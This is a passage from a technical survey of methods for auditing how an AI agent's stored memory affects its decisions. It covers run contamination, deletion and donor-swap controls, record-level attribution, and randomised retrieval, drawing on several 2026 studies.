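Conditions can also contaminate each other by writing to the same store. If the first run saves a note about its decision, the second may read it. Signs of this are results that depend on run order, or a store whose hash at the start of the second run differs from the original snapshot's. To prevent it, the experimenter gives every run its own copy of the store. *MemSecBench* (2026) restores each test phase independently from one verified snapshot for this reason.

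Software for undoing an agent's actions may not be enough to restore the decision point. *Planarian* (2026) can return an agent's files and remote services to an earlier state, but it leaves the agent's conversation unchanged, including the record of its failed attempts. Keeping that record helps an agent recover from mistakes, but in an audit it would carry one run's history into the next.

Reading from memory can change it, because some systems strengthen a record each time they use it. *LSREP* (2026), which replays past conversations to test one such system, found that the test questions became the main source of strengthening. If an experimenter asks the same question ten times without restoring the memory store, each run may therefore test a slightly different memory.

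A cached answer produces the opposite error, because it makes conditions look more alike than they are. Suppose a program caches answers by the text of the customer's request alone, ignoring the past cases. The model answers once with the cases marked DENY, and the program returns that same answer when they are marked APPROVE. The experimenter then concludes that memory had no effect. Word-for-word identical outputs are a warning sign, and a missing entry for the second run in the log of model calls confirms the problem.

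*mimeo* (2026), a tool that turns experts' public writing into instructions for agents, labels each cached result with a fingerprint of the inputs, the prompt text and the output format. For a memory audit, the fingerprint must cover the memory too. The tool's experiment programs also skip any run whose ID already has a result file. This lets interrupted work resume, but if two conditions shared an ID, the second would never run. Each repeat also needs its own ID, or the experimenter will count one answer several times.

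The content of a deleted memory can also survive in other records. Suppose an experimenter deletes the note "prefers four bags" but leaves a summary saying that the user "travels with a lot of luggage". A search for the deleted words would find nothing, so the experimenter has to read the final request for the same meaning in other words. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) addresses this by tracing which records came from a faulty one and quarantining them so that the agent cannot retrieve them.

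An agent's report that it has deleted a memory is not good evidence that the memory is gone. *MemSecBench* ignores both these reports and the delete commands, and compares the contents of the store before and after. It also checks that the harmless memories are still there. *MMLA* (2026) warns about a less obvious failure, in which the experimenter clears only the search index. The records are then still in the store, and anything that reads it directly can find them.

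The hardest leak to diagnose is a hosted model that changes while its name stays the same. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a hosted model to rank ten candidates and sent the same requests again the next day. The rankings agreed at 0.78, against the 0.99 they had required in advance, although the recorded information about the model had not changed. In a follow-up test, agreement was 0.805 between requests on the same day and 0.800 between requests on different days. Most of the disagreement therefore did not depend on the passage of time, as it would have if a new model version had caused it.

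The same request can produce different text even with the same seed, partly because providers process requests in batches. *Inquest* explains that the other requests in a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding and sometimes the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model with the same seed and reproduced none of four replies, though they could not rule out that the service had ignored the seed. With a model on a system they controlled, they reproduced all 34 replies.

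This makes it easy to mistake ordinary variation for a changed model. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reran three models on biomedical questions after five days, and 46.5% of the results near the pass mark flipped. The paper attributes such flips partly to changes in the hosted services, but without a same-day comparison it is hard to know how many would have flipped anyway. Zhu and Zhang's candidates were also extremely close in quality, so their rankings were unusually easy to change. Clear-cut decisions should be more stable, but many memory audits deliberately use decisions between closely matched options.

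Running an open-weight model from a saved checkpoint prevents version changes but does not guarantee identical outputs. Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to remove the effect of batching, but the software helped only when traffic was light. Heavy traffic raised disagreement more than eightfold. With a hosted model, the best protection is to alternate the conditions within a short period, so that a change in the service affects them about equally, and to send a fixed set of reference requests throughout. A shift in the reference answers is a warning of such a change only if it exceeds the variation between identical requests sent on the same day.

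## Removing, swapping and scrambling memory, with controls

Once the restored copies match, the experimenter can change the memory in one of them. Deleting the memory changes more than its content. Suppose the booking agent is asked for "the same number of bags as last time", and it books two bags with a note that records two, and none without the note. The note may have supplied the number, but deleting it also shortened the prompt and left the heading "Earlier bookings" with nothing under it. The agent may have taken the empty heading to mean no bags.

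### Six basic interventions

Each intervention in the table has its own side effects, so experimenters combine several interventions. A *donor history* is a history from another episode that replaces the system's own.

| Intervention | What it changes besides the content | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the memory | The length and layout of the prompt; instructions that mention the memory now refer to nothing | The evidence alone produced the output |
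| Replace it with a donor history | Names, dates and other details, some of which may clash with the evidence | Any history of this kind would have had the same effect |
| Replace it with irrelevant text of equal length | The topic and often the style | The length of the prompt, or the position of the evidence in it, caused the change |
| Scramble it | How readable and natural the text is | The topic or vocabulary was enough, whatever the records meant |
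| Reinstall it unchanged | Timestamps, record numbers or the search index, if the software rewrites them | The editing procedure caused the change |
| Restore it after removal | The same, plus anything the system wrote while the memory was missing | The removal did lasting damage, or the system drifted in the meantime |

In the booking example, the donor note must record a number other than two. Otherwise, the test could not distinguish an agent that uses the note from one that books two bags by default. When the experimenter puts the original note back, an agent that uses it should book two bags. When irrelevant text replaces the note, the agent should behave as it does with no note.

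The experimenter should measure length in tokens, the words or parts of words that models read, because two passages with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. The count should come from the model's own tokenizer. Temkit's control was looser. It replaced earlier judgements with the same number of factual questions, which kept the number of exchanges fixed but not necessarily their length.

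The effect of scrambling depends on what the experimenter shuffles. If they shuffle the words of "last booking: two bags", the word "two" remains and the agent can still get the number right. Shuffling every word of a long history produces gibberish, which may change the output for reasons unrelated to memory. Experimenters can avoid both problems by keeping each record readable and exchanging details between records.

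Reinstalling the memory unchanged is a useful control because some stores rank recently edited records first. In such a store, writing the original note back would move it to the top of the search results, which could change the decision. If that happens, the experimenter cannot attribute the effect of a donor note to its content.

Restoring the memory after removal matters most when the same system keeps running between conditions. When Liu and colleagues corrected the corrupted validity status of stored records, accuracy recovered almost completely, which makes it unlikely that the corruption had done other damage. If the experimenter sends each prompt separately from a clean copy, restoring the memory only recreates the original prompt, though the extra run can still reveal drift in a hosted model.

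### Removing the history while a tool keeps the data

An experimenter can also hide a history from the model but leave the same data available elsewhere in the system. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, did this with agents that choose laboratory experiments. In one task, the agent searched 1,728 combinations of ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration for the one that gave a chemical reaction the highest yield. It proposed five combinations in each of ten rounds, and the researchers looked up the results in a published dataset.

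The agent's prompt listed every earlier result. The agent could also call a tool that fitted a statistical model to those results and ranked the untested combinations. The agent could set the tool to favour high predicted yields, or to give extra weight to combinations whose yield was uncertain.

Without the tool, the models kept proposing candidates close to those already in the prompt, although 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploration. The tool reduced but did not eliminate this tendency. Akke and colleagues suspected that the listed results were limiting the models, so they removed the list and left the data in the tool. They ran this version with five models on seven datasets.

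The agents then favoured uncertain candidates to about the same degree as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method that chooses by drawing at random from plausible outcomes. Their stated intention to explore also matched their choices more closely. Removing the list had no clear effect on how good the discovered candidates were.

Whether the evidence was equal depends on whether the system is taken to be the whole agent or the model alone. The tool had access to all the results in both versions, so the agent as a whole could still learn from them. The model itself could not, because without the list it received a ranking in place of the individual measurements. It could no longer check whether one surprising result was driving that ranking. If the measured yields count as evidence, removing the list changed the evidence as well as the memory.

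Akke and colleagues also switched off the tool's filters in the runs without history. These filters normally let the model include or exclude candidates by their components, such as a particular ligand. Without a history, the model kept applying the same filters because it had no record of which ones it had used, and the researchers considered this an artificial failure.

To separate the two changes, they tested all four combinations of list and filters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One outcome was novelty, the share of a candidate's components that differed from those of the closest candidate already tested. With the full chemical description in the prompt, the standard agent's novelty was 23 to 36 percentage points below that of random choice (all ranges here are 95% intervals). Removing only the list raised novelty by 3 to 6 points, while removing only the filters raised it by at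 most 1 point, so the list accounts for most of the change.

The filters mattered slightly more for how strongly the agent favoured uncertain candidates. In prompts that replaced the chemistry with arbitrary labels, removing the list raised this measure by 0.43 to 1.27, and removing the filters raised it by 0.04 to 0.48. The standard agent scored between −2.09 and −1.59, where negative values mean avoiding uncertainty.

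Even so, the experiment does not show that the models explore well without the list. With no results to examine, a model can rely on little besides the tool's ranking, so its choices may look more exploratory because they follow the tool more closely. The closer match between intentions and choices also fits this explanation, since a model can act on an intention to explore by asking the tool for uncertain candidates. Removing the list also shortened the prompt, and no condition replaced the list with irrelevant text of equal length.

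The two versions of the tool also chose different experiments and got different results, so by the later rounds of each campaign they held different data. The study therefore estimates a total effect. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter could save one campaign after five rounds, present the same results with and without the list, and record only the next five proposals.

Akke and colleagues also reinterpret an earlier study, which found that shuffling the measured outcomes among past candidates barely affected performance and concluded that models ignore experimental feedback. In their reading, the shuffled history still listed the same candidates, which may have kept the models searching in the same area.

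### Scoring correct changes and unnecessary ones

Removing a history tests only whether the output changes. To score whether it changes correctly, the experimenter needs to know which choice is warranted. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) uses one score to cover both correct and unnecessary responses. An agent shows "causal state binding" if its action follows the piece of state that should decide the case and does not change with irrelevant cues.

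The agent must answer with one of six codes: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall a prior commitment, or "invalid or unmapped". The scoring program also assigns the last code to any answer it cannot classify. Each case starts with A as the correct action, and Jia runs it under six conditions.

| Condition | Correct action afterwards |
|---|---|
| No change | A |
| The decisive reason now supports B | B |
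| A prior commitment conflicts with the immediate impulse | Recall the commitment |
| A stop signal or constraint rules out the first choice | Veto |
| A long-term commitment supports continuing | A |
| An irrelevant cue appears | A |

Jia fixed these targets before running the models and kept them out of the prompts. For each kind of state, the score is

P(correct action | decisive change) − P(action other than A | irrelevant cue)

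The subtraction penalises an agent that changes its answer whenever the prompt changes. An agent that always chose B would be right every time the reason moved to B but wrong every time an irrelevant cue appeared, so it would score 1 − 1 = 0. Scores can also be negative. In one set of cases, an agent without its record of reasons never switched to B when it should have and abandoned A in 30% of the cases with an irrelevant cue, so it scored −0.30.

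The main experiment compared four versions of an agent and produced 57,816 scored records from seven collections of cases. The full version had a memory, a description of itself, a record of reasons and a veto mechanism. One version lacked only the record of reasons, and another lacked only the veto. A high-randomness version lacked all four components and sampled its answers at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

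Removing the reasons lowered the average score for responding to reasons from 0.97 to −0.04, while the veto score stayed at 0.95. Removing the veto lowered the veto score from 0.99 to −0.01, while the reason score stayed at 0.98. Each removal therefore disabled the response it targeted and left the other intact, which a general loss of ability would not explain. The high-randomness version scored close to zero on reasons, memory and vetoes.

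For a memory audit, the main experiment has an important gap, because it included no version that lacked only memory. The full agent scored 0.77 on memory and the high-randomness agent scored about zero, but the two differ in four components and in temperature. Jia acknowledges that this comparison gives the full agent more relevant information and does not rely on it alone.

An agent could also score a perfect 1 on long-term commitments without using any state, simply by always choosing A, because A is the correct action both before and after the change. In addition, the prompts contained a "module-lesion rule" for the version under test. If this rule told the model to disregard its reasons, the reason score would have fallen because the model obeyed the rule, not because it lacked the information.

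### Controls for missing and mismatched state

Jia ran experiments separate from the 57,816 records to test other explanations. These experiments used four open-weight models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Mistral model), three agent designs and 20 kinds of task, for a total of 240 combinations. The table compares each control with the same agent when it had the correct state. The strict removal covers only the largest Qwen model, so it has 60 combinations.

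| Control | What the agent had to work with | Average loss of accuracy | Combinations in which the correct state did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fields | The task and the permitted actions, without the structured entries for state | 55 points | 238 of 240 |
| Scrambled context | The decisive context from a different case | 90 points | 240 of 240 |
| Action frequency | No decisive context; actions drawn at the rates the full agent chose them | 59 points | 236 of 240 |
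| Ordinary removal | The prompt without the targeted state | 4 points | 193 of 240 |
| Strict removal | The prompt without any of the decisive context | 96 points | 60 of 60 |

The action-frequency control tests whether an agent could score well just by choosing common actions often. The large loss rules this out as a full explanation.

The scrambled control is a donor swap, because the agent receives readable state from another case. It hurt performance more than having no state fields did. An agent without state will sometimes guess correctly, but one that follows another case's state will usually be wrong, so the larger drop suggests that the agents were following the donor's state.

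Ordinary removal lowered accuracy by only 4 points, while strict removal, which took out the decisive context more completely, lowered it from 0.998 to 0.037. The most likely reason for the difference is that ordinary removal left enough clues elsewhere in the prompt for the models to recover the answer. An experimenter who ran only the ordinary test might have concluded that the state hardly mattered.

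An accuracy of 0.037 is also much lower than random guessing, which would score about 0.17 with six actions and 0.25 with four, so the model must have kept choosing actions that were rarely the target. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how often the targets matched the model's default action. No agent could have kept a high score, because the strict removal took away the information that determined the target. The test is good evidence that the answer had not leaked into the rest of the prompt, but weaker evidence about how the model uses its state.

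Jia controlled for length in a smaller experiment, which gave Qwen2.5-1.5B two versions of 40 cases, padded to the same number of tokens, and fixed the length of the replies. Accuracy was 0.900 when the prompt contained the decisive state and 0.325 when it contained only the usual frequencies of the actions. Length cannot explain that difference, but the experiment tested only one small model. An earlier attempt with larger models matched the prompts' length but failed the preset criterion for total length.

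### When the memory contains the answer

The removal tests check whether the decisive state is necessary. Jia also tested whether it is sufficient by giving two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max, only the decisive field, the one entry that determines the correct action. Each model chose among four permitted actions in 120 cases per condition. Both chose the correct action every time, as they did with the full state. The control with the highest accuracy, 0.208, supplied only the usual frequencies of the actions. With only the surface description of the case, accuracy was 0.033.

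When the decisive field came from another case, accuracy fell to 0.008 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.017 for Qwen3-Max. GPT-5.4 mini took the action in the borrowed field 96% of the time, and Qwen3-Max did so 53% of the time. These rates are more informative than the fall in accuracy because they show how often the wrong state determined the action.

The main weakness of the test is that the decisive field contained the code of the correct action, even though Jia hid the scorer's copy of the answer. A model that finds "veto" in its instructions and replies "veto" may only be following an instruction. At the refund desk, by contrast, the past cases recorded what someone had decided about other customers, and nothing told the model to repeat those decisions.

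Jia also tested whether the state-binding score predicts success on real software problems. Six models had to name the files that needed changing for 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench repair tasks. A baseline predicted their successes from factors such as which model was used, the repository and the model's stated confidence. Adding the score raised the baseline's AUC from 0.873 to 0.935. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success is ranked above a randomly chosen failure.

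Part of this improvement may be circular. An answer counted as a success only if it broke none of a list of rules, one of which was against following scrambled state. The diagnostic runs also included scrambled state, so if the score uses those runs, the predictor and the outcome partly measure the same behaviour.

Jia uses "causal" only for changes the experimenter makes to the prompt or the state, and does not claim to have found a mechanism inside the model or shown that its reasoning caused its actions. The list of actions is deliberately narrow, and the results apply to the prompts, agent designs and models tested. The software experiment covers finding the right file, not repairing it. Jia also failed to find a high-randomness control whose answers varied about as much as the full agent's.

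### Testing labels that give away the answer

*Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* deals directly with the problem of state that contains the answer. It studies what a model should do with four stored records about a user when a new task arrives. The model can use the memory, ignore it, update it or ask the user. The paper sets out a five-stage protocol for auditing any label that a model writes down, or receives, before it decides:

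1. Check the dataset for shortcuts, such as wording that gives away the answer.
2. Change one part of the prompt at a time.
3. Check whether the label determines the answer. If it does, report any test that supplies the label as *label-conditioning*, meaning only that the model responds to a label associated with the answer.
4. Replace the label with separate judgements about the memory, such as whether it is relevant, current or superseded.
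5. Keep a record of unreadable replies, rejected requests and changes of model.

The check for shortcuts overturned the researchers' early result. On a first set of 480 examples, a prompt that asked for the state of the memory seemed to improve decisions considerably. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies got 89.6% of the same examples right, so most of the answers could be predicted from the wording alone. The set also had no examples where the correct choice was to ignore the memory.

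The researchers then built 160 new examples in 40 families of four. Within each family, the task is identically worded and only the stored records differ, so that each of the four choices is correct once. This is close to the frozen-evidence design, with the warranted choice fixed in advance for every history. Two annotators who had not seen the answers agreed with all 160.

On these examples, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B to name the state of the memory before choosing. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 44.6% for Llama and from 54.8% to 58.1% for GPT-OSS, but either increase could be due to chance. Showing the models definitions of the four states, without asking them to name one, raised accuracy more, to 53.1% for Llama and 59.8% for GPT-OSS. But each state corresponds to exactly one choice, so the definitions may have helped by revealing how the answers were organised.

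Next, the researchers supplied the label themselves. The correct label raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for Llama and 11.9 for GPT-OSS. A wrong label lowered it by 7.9 points for Llama and 3.1 for GPT-OSS, though the drop for GPT-OSS could be due to chance. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* classifies these effects as label-conditioning, rather than proof that the models decide through an internal state, because each label goes with only one choice.

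The same objection applies to Jia's test with only the decisive field, where the action code linked the field even more directly to the choice. In the memory experiment, the labels were descriptions such as "Conflicting-or-Superseded", and the prompt did not explain which choice went with each. Even with the correct label, Llama chose correctly in only 52.7% of cases and GPT-OSS in 65.0%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that Jia's perfect scores were due in large part to the action code.

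Replacing the label with separate judgements about the memory did not improve Llama's choices either. The provider rejected the requests for this test on GPT-OSS, so the protocol's alternative to answer-revealing labels was tested only on Llama.

Average accuracy can mislead on these families, because a model that ignored the stored records would give the same answer to all four versions of a task and still score 25%. The models scored higher than 25% but rarely got all four versions right. An audit of memory should therefore report both average accuracy and how often a model makes the warranted choice under every history in a family.

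An experimenter can keep the answer out of the memory by storing a fact that the model has to combine with the evidence. In the booking example, the user could ask for "one more bag than last time". If the note records two bags, the warranted choice is three, and if a donor note records four, it is five. An agent that copies the number from its notes would wrongly book two and four.

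## Tracing an effect to one record or one feature of the record

A donor history can show that memory changed a decision, but a memory may hold dozens of records, each with several features. For example, an agent that picks the option with the best result in its log may be responding to the score, the option's name or the record's place at the top of the list.

In *ReplayLens*, Xu and colleagues separate these possibilities for logs that pair an action with a measured result. They imagine a team merging two experiment logs in which strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1. The merge could attach the high score to B, move the intact records to new positions, or rename both strategies.

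The table shows how three simple rules would respond. The averaging rule picks the strategy with the highest average score, the name-preferring rule picks whatever is called "A", and the first-record rule picks the strategy at the top of the log. The last three columns give the strategy that actually runs, under its original name.

| Change | Log afterwards, in order | Averaging rule | Name-preferring rule | First-record rule |
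|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Swap the scores | A 0.1, B 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Move the intact pairs | B 0.1, A 0.9 | A | A | B |
| Exchange the names in the log and the menu | B 0.9, A 0.1 | A | B | A |
| Exchange the names in the log only | B 0.9, A 0.1 | B | A | B |

All three rules choose A from the original log. If they also default to A when the log is empty, switching the memory off doesn't distinguish them either. But each rule produces a different pattern of choices across the four edits.

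Swapping the two strategies' names in the log produces the same log whether or not the names are also swapped in the menu. If the menu names are swapped too, choosing "B" runs the strategy that really scored 0.9, so a rule that follows scores is unaffected. If the menu stays as it was, choosing "B" runs the strategy that really scored 0.1.

### Why memory-on and memory-off tests can miss the difference

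Xu and colleagues prove that two systems can give matching answers both with memory on and with memory off, yet respond differently to these edits. Their proof starts with any system that builds its state from records, and a fixed list of questions. The system answers each question twice, once with the log in place and once with the log empty. A second system looks up those answers, using the first set when memory is on and the second when it is off.

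The two systems are equally accurate, and switching memory off has the same effect on both. But the second system, a copy of the first, never reads the records, so rearranging them cannot change its answers. In one such pair, switching memory on changed 37% of each system's choices. Reassigning the names in the log changed 67% of the original's choices and none of the copy's.

The proof covers only the listed questions, and nobody would deploy a table of copied answers. Xu and colleagues therefore trained two memory writers separately on the same task, without copying. Each history had 32 records, eight for each of four options. The correct choice was the option with the highest total after subtracting 0.5 from every score. The additive writer kept a running total for each option, while the recurrent writer updated 16 numbers after each record.

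The two writers mentioned earlier matched with memory on and off. Moving intact records changed none of the additive writer's choices but 54% to 80% of the recurrent writer's.

Arithmetic explains why order made no difference to the additive writer. Its state has the form

S = s₀ + Σ φ(kₜ, uₜ)

where s₀ is the starting state, kₜ is the option in record t, uₜ is its score, and φ is a calculation that ignores the record's position. In the two-record example, A contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and B contributes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The totals are the same whichever record comes first, so the state and the choice stay the same too.

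If a writer's choices change when intact records are reordered, the writer therefore cannot be a sum of this kind. Unchanged choices are weaker evidence that it is one, because order can alter the stored state slightly without changing any decision the experimenter tests. In a blind trial on writers with hidden rules, the method missed one order-dependent writer for this reason.

The recurrent writer may also have been reacting to unfamiliar input. During its training, the eight records for each option always formed an unbroken block, but moving records in the test broke up these blocks. In a follow-up, training on shuffled histories reduced the response to record order by 28 percentage points on average. However, all ten writers in the follow-up missed the preset standard for learning the task, so it is unclear whether varied training would remove the dependence on order.

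### Scores, names and positions with GPT-6 Astra

These tests need only the log and the reply, so they also work on a hosted model. Xu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra logs of 24 earlier results and asked it to choose among four ways of selecting training data for a classifier. They built 192 logs so that simple rules, such as choosing the highest average, the highest total or the most recent record, would lead to different choices.

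Swapping the scores changed 81% of the decisions. Moving the intact records or renaming the options throughout changed none. Renaming the options only in the log changed every decision. The results were the same whether the options had descriptive names or arbitrary one-character labels.

Astra always chose the option with the highest average score, both on the original logs and on the logs with swapped scores. Choosing the highest total score would have matched only 64% of its decisions on the original logs. This is strong evidence that Astra's choices followed the scores on these logs, although some other rule could produce the same choices.

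When the log contained no scores, the options' names affected decisions slightly. Renaming the options throughout changed about 12% of decisions with descriptive names and essentially none with arbitrary labels, after a correction for variation between repeated calls.

Other models may depend more on position. In separate tests, moving intact records changed 15% of decisions by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and at most 2% of decisions by three versions of GPT-5.6. The test procedures also differed between the two model families, so model size may not explain the difference.

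Record order can also affect a decision by changing the text the model receives. Xu and colleagues tested a store that kept only the last 16 of 32 events. Loading the same events in a different order changed which ones it kept, so the model received different text in all 192 test cases. About 57% of its decisions changed, again after correction for repeated calls. A store that kept averages supplied the same text in either order, and the decisions barely changed. An auditor should therefore check whether the model received the same text in both orders before attributing an order effect to the model.

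### Swapped scores when the agent can collect new results

Xu and colleagues also tested whether new measurements would overcome the effect of a misleading log. A GPT-6 Astra agent received measurements of eight classifier configurations, ran three new experiments and chose a final configuration from 96 options. The table gives averages over 48 tasks, with two runs per task and condition. Disagreement between repeated runs of the same condition has been subtracted from the percentages, so they can fall below zero.

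| Change to the log | First experiment changed | Final choice changed | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.618 |
| Scores swapped | 71% | 88% | 0.359 |
| Intact records moved | 3% | 0% | 0.617 |
| Names changed throughout | −4% | −2% | 0.619 |

Only the first experiment measures the direct effect of the log, because every later choice also depends on what the new experiments found.

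When the scores in the log were swapped, the agent scored 0.359. This was worse than random search, which ran three experiments at random, submitted the best recorded result and scored 0.443. Submitting the configuration with the highest score in the swapped log, without any new experiments, scored 0.342. This is close to the agent's result, so falsely high scores probably determined many of its submissions.

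The result is weaker evidence against the agent than it first appears, because the agent's tool accepted only untried configurations. An agent that doubted a recorded score could not measure that configuration again.

In a code-debugging experiment, the agent could read the code of twelve candidate fixes and run three tests before submitting one. Its log listed the test results of four fixes. Swapping those results changed which fix the agent tested first in 60% of comparisons, but changed which fix it submitted in only 17%. Moving or renaming the records never changed which fix it submitted.

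Swapped results also lowered the average pass rate on hidden tests from 100% to 87.5%. With only 24 tasks, the interval for this drop runs from zero to 29 points. The agent's access to the code may explain why it recovered more often here than in the planning experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

### Deleting one record and rerunning the decision

To find out which record mattered, the experimenter can delete one, rerun the decision and measure the change. The effect of record i is

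average output with all records − average output without record i

Deleting each of 20 records in turn, with ten repeats per condition, takes 210 runs, including ten with the full memory. If a search tool selects the records, deleting one from the store may bring another into the prompt, so the measured effect also includes the effect of the replacement. Deleting the record from the final prompt instead avoids this.

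Deleting one record at a time fails to reveal a record's effect when another record contains the same information. Suppose a user asks a booking agent for "the same number of bags as last time", and both the booking confirmation and a summary of the conversation list two bags. The agent books two bags if it sees either record, and none if it sees neither. Deleting only one record leaves the booking unchanged, so each record appears to have no effect, even though deleting both changes the booking.

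*Group deletion* solves this by removing both records at once. The experimenter has to choose the groups, and testing every pair among 20 records takes 190 conditions, or 1,900 runs at ten repeats each. Grouping records that state the same fact takes far fewer runs, but it fails if the experimenter overlooks a paraphrase.

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, does not require choosing groups of records. It adds the records to an empty memory in every possible order and averages the change each record makes when it is added. Whichever of the confirmation and the summary comes first changes the booking, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets credit for half of the full effect.

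An exact calculation for n records requires a result for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. For 20 records, that is 1,048,576 combinations, or about ten million runs if each is run ten times. Sampling 200 random orders would take about 3,800 runs, with one run per combination, but gives only an estimate.

The Shapley value also doesn't show how the records work together. Suppose one record says that the last trip was to Lisbon, and another says that the user took two bags to Lisbon. The agent needs both records to decide to book two bags. The table compares this case with the duplicates, counting a change between booking two bags and not booking them as 1.

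| Records | Deleting either one | Adding either one to an empty memory | Removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two parts of one fact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same whether any one of the records is enough to produce the effect or the records produce it only together. Deleting one record at a time misses the effect in the first case, and adding one record at a time misses it in the second, so running both tests distinguishes the cases with little compute.

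### Two methods that score individual records

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tests each memory record separately with a method called Causal Memory Intervention. GPT-4.1 answers the same question with no memory, with one candidate record, and with an altered version of that record. The method keeps the record if the answer with it scores higher than the answer without memory and at least as high as the answer with the altered version.

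The test used 87 questions about long conversations and 491 records. On a scale from 0 to 1, useful records raised the answer score by 0.307 on average. Irrelevant records changed it by −0.009 and deliberately misleading ones by −0.033. Misleading records may have done little harm because the model succeeded on only 3% of questions without memory, so its score could not fall much further. A misleading record could have a much larger effect alongside a correct one.

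The check against altered records is also too weak to exclude benefits that depend on brittle wording, which is its stated purpose. A record passes even if altering it removes the entire benefit, because the original still scores higher. On average, though, altering a useful record lowered the score by only 0.027 points, so most of the benefit survived.

Answers based on the records that Causal Memory Intervention selected scored 0.846, compared with 0.839 for ordinary similarity search. The method selected none of the 54 misleading records, while the rates in the paper imply that similarity search selected 53. But the method used the expected answer to score each record and filtered out records labeled as harmful, so this result does not show that the intervention itself detected the misleading records. A deployed agent has neither the expected answer nor the labels.

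After a harmful output occurs, *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes one retrieved record, reruns the request and checks whether the harm disappears. A separate score marks records that contradict similar records in the store. The method ranks records by giving 60% of the weight to the score from this deletion test and 40% to the contradiction score, then removes the highest-ranked records.

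The table shows how often GPT-4o still produced the harmful result after different removals. Harmful records made up 20% of the stores for question answering and 15% of those for an online shopping task.

| Basis for removing records | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 70% | 83% |
| Random choice | 74% | 87% |
| Deletion score alone | 32% | 48% |
| Contradiction score alone | 46% | 47% |
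| Both scores | 0% | 0% |

The deletion score identified harmful records much better than chance, but it missed enough to leave a substantial problem. The combined score's perfect result, 0% harmful outputs, depends on the weighting. With 40% or 80% of the weight on the deletion score, between 29% and 36% of outputs remained harmful. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same kinds of task, so the 0% may partly reflect a favourable choice of weight.

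The method also failed abruptly when harmful records became more common. In question answering, harmful results rose from 0% to 60% when the share of harmful records increased from 20% to 25%. In shopping, they rose from 0% to 87% when the share increased from 15% to 24%. Tan and colleagues attribute this to harmful records supporting one another, so that when one is removed, others still produce the same output. The duplicate bookings show how this could happen, but testing the explanation would require deleting harmful records in groups.

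*Counterfactual Ablation for Memory-Utility Evaluation* (2026), a preregistered case study, removed each retrieved memory in turn and labelled it by the change in the answer's correctness. It then used these labels to train a model that ranks memories. The study reports Spearman correlations of −0.024 to +0.161 for this signal across four large runs, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The confidence interval included zero in the run the study treats as decisive. The abstract does not say which two quantities were correlated, so these figures alone do not show that the labels were poor.

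With five memories per question, the trained model initially beat similarity search by 4 to 8 percentage points on four datasets, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. A standard keyword search then beat the model by 13 to 22 points on three of the four. On held-out examples, the model could not tell the labels apart. The study therefore offers little evidence that a model can learn from single deletions which memories will be useful, although a better model or more reliable labels might improve the results.

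### Why ordinary retrieval logs are not enough

Rerunning decisions to measure each record's effect takes a lot of compute, but *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) explains that existing logs often can't be used instead. Measuring a record's effect on a particular request requires runs in which the model saw the record and runs in which it did not, and a typical retriever returns the same records every time it receives the same request and store.

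Suppose that for a particular flight-booking request, the retriever always returns a note about baggage and never returns a note that the user needs an aisle seat. The logs contain no run without the baggage note and no run with the seat note, so collecting more logs of the same request can't show how either note affects the booking. Comparing different requests runs into the earlier problem that some records appear mainly with easy requests.

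Deleting a record from the store solves only half of the problem. Behnam and Wang write the effect of storing a record as

U = P × U_R

where P is the probability that the retriever returns the record for this request, and U_R is the record's effect once the model sees it. For the baggage note, P is 1, so deleting the note reveals its effect. For the seat note, P is 0, so U is 0 whatever the value of U_R. Deleting the note leaves the prompt unchanged, and the estimate is the same as for a useless record.

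Behnam and Wang examined records that the benchmarks mark as necessary for answering a question. The retriever never returned 54% of the 113 necessary records in their main sample from LongMemEval, or 67% of the 359 in LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. Records that are never retrieved have no measured effect, so a retention policy that discarded all records without one could delete information that the user needs.

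Randomising part of the retrieval makes it possible to estimate each record's effect. The model receives six records. The retriever selects most of them as usual, and the software draws the rest at random from a chosen pool, so that each record in the pool appears almost the same number of times. With 90 runs, two random places and a pool of 32 records, each record appears five or six times. Its estimated effect is the average score in runs where it appeared minus the average in the other runs.

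Suppose the agent chooses the right seat in five of the six runs that include the seat note, and in 28 of the other 84. The estimated effect is 83% − 33%, or 50 percentage points. The standard error is about 16 points, mostly because the note appeared in only six runs.

The number of runs grows with the size of the pool. For at least n appearances per record, the experimenter needs about

n × (records in the pool) / (random places per run)

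If each run has two places filled at random, including each of 32 records five times takes 80 runs. Doing the same for all 487 records in the average LongMemEval store would take 1,218 runs for a single question.

Behnam and Wang compared this method with randomly deleting records from the store, using the same number of runs. In 52% of the random deletions, the retriever returned exactly the same records as before. The estimates from random deletion ranked a necessary record above an unnecessary one 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With randomised retrieval, the figure was 66%. The improvement came almost entirely from records the retriever never returned. The two methods did equally well on records it usually returned.

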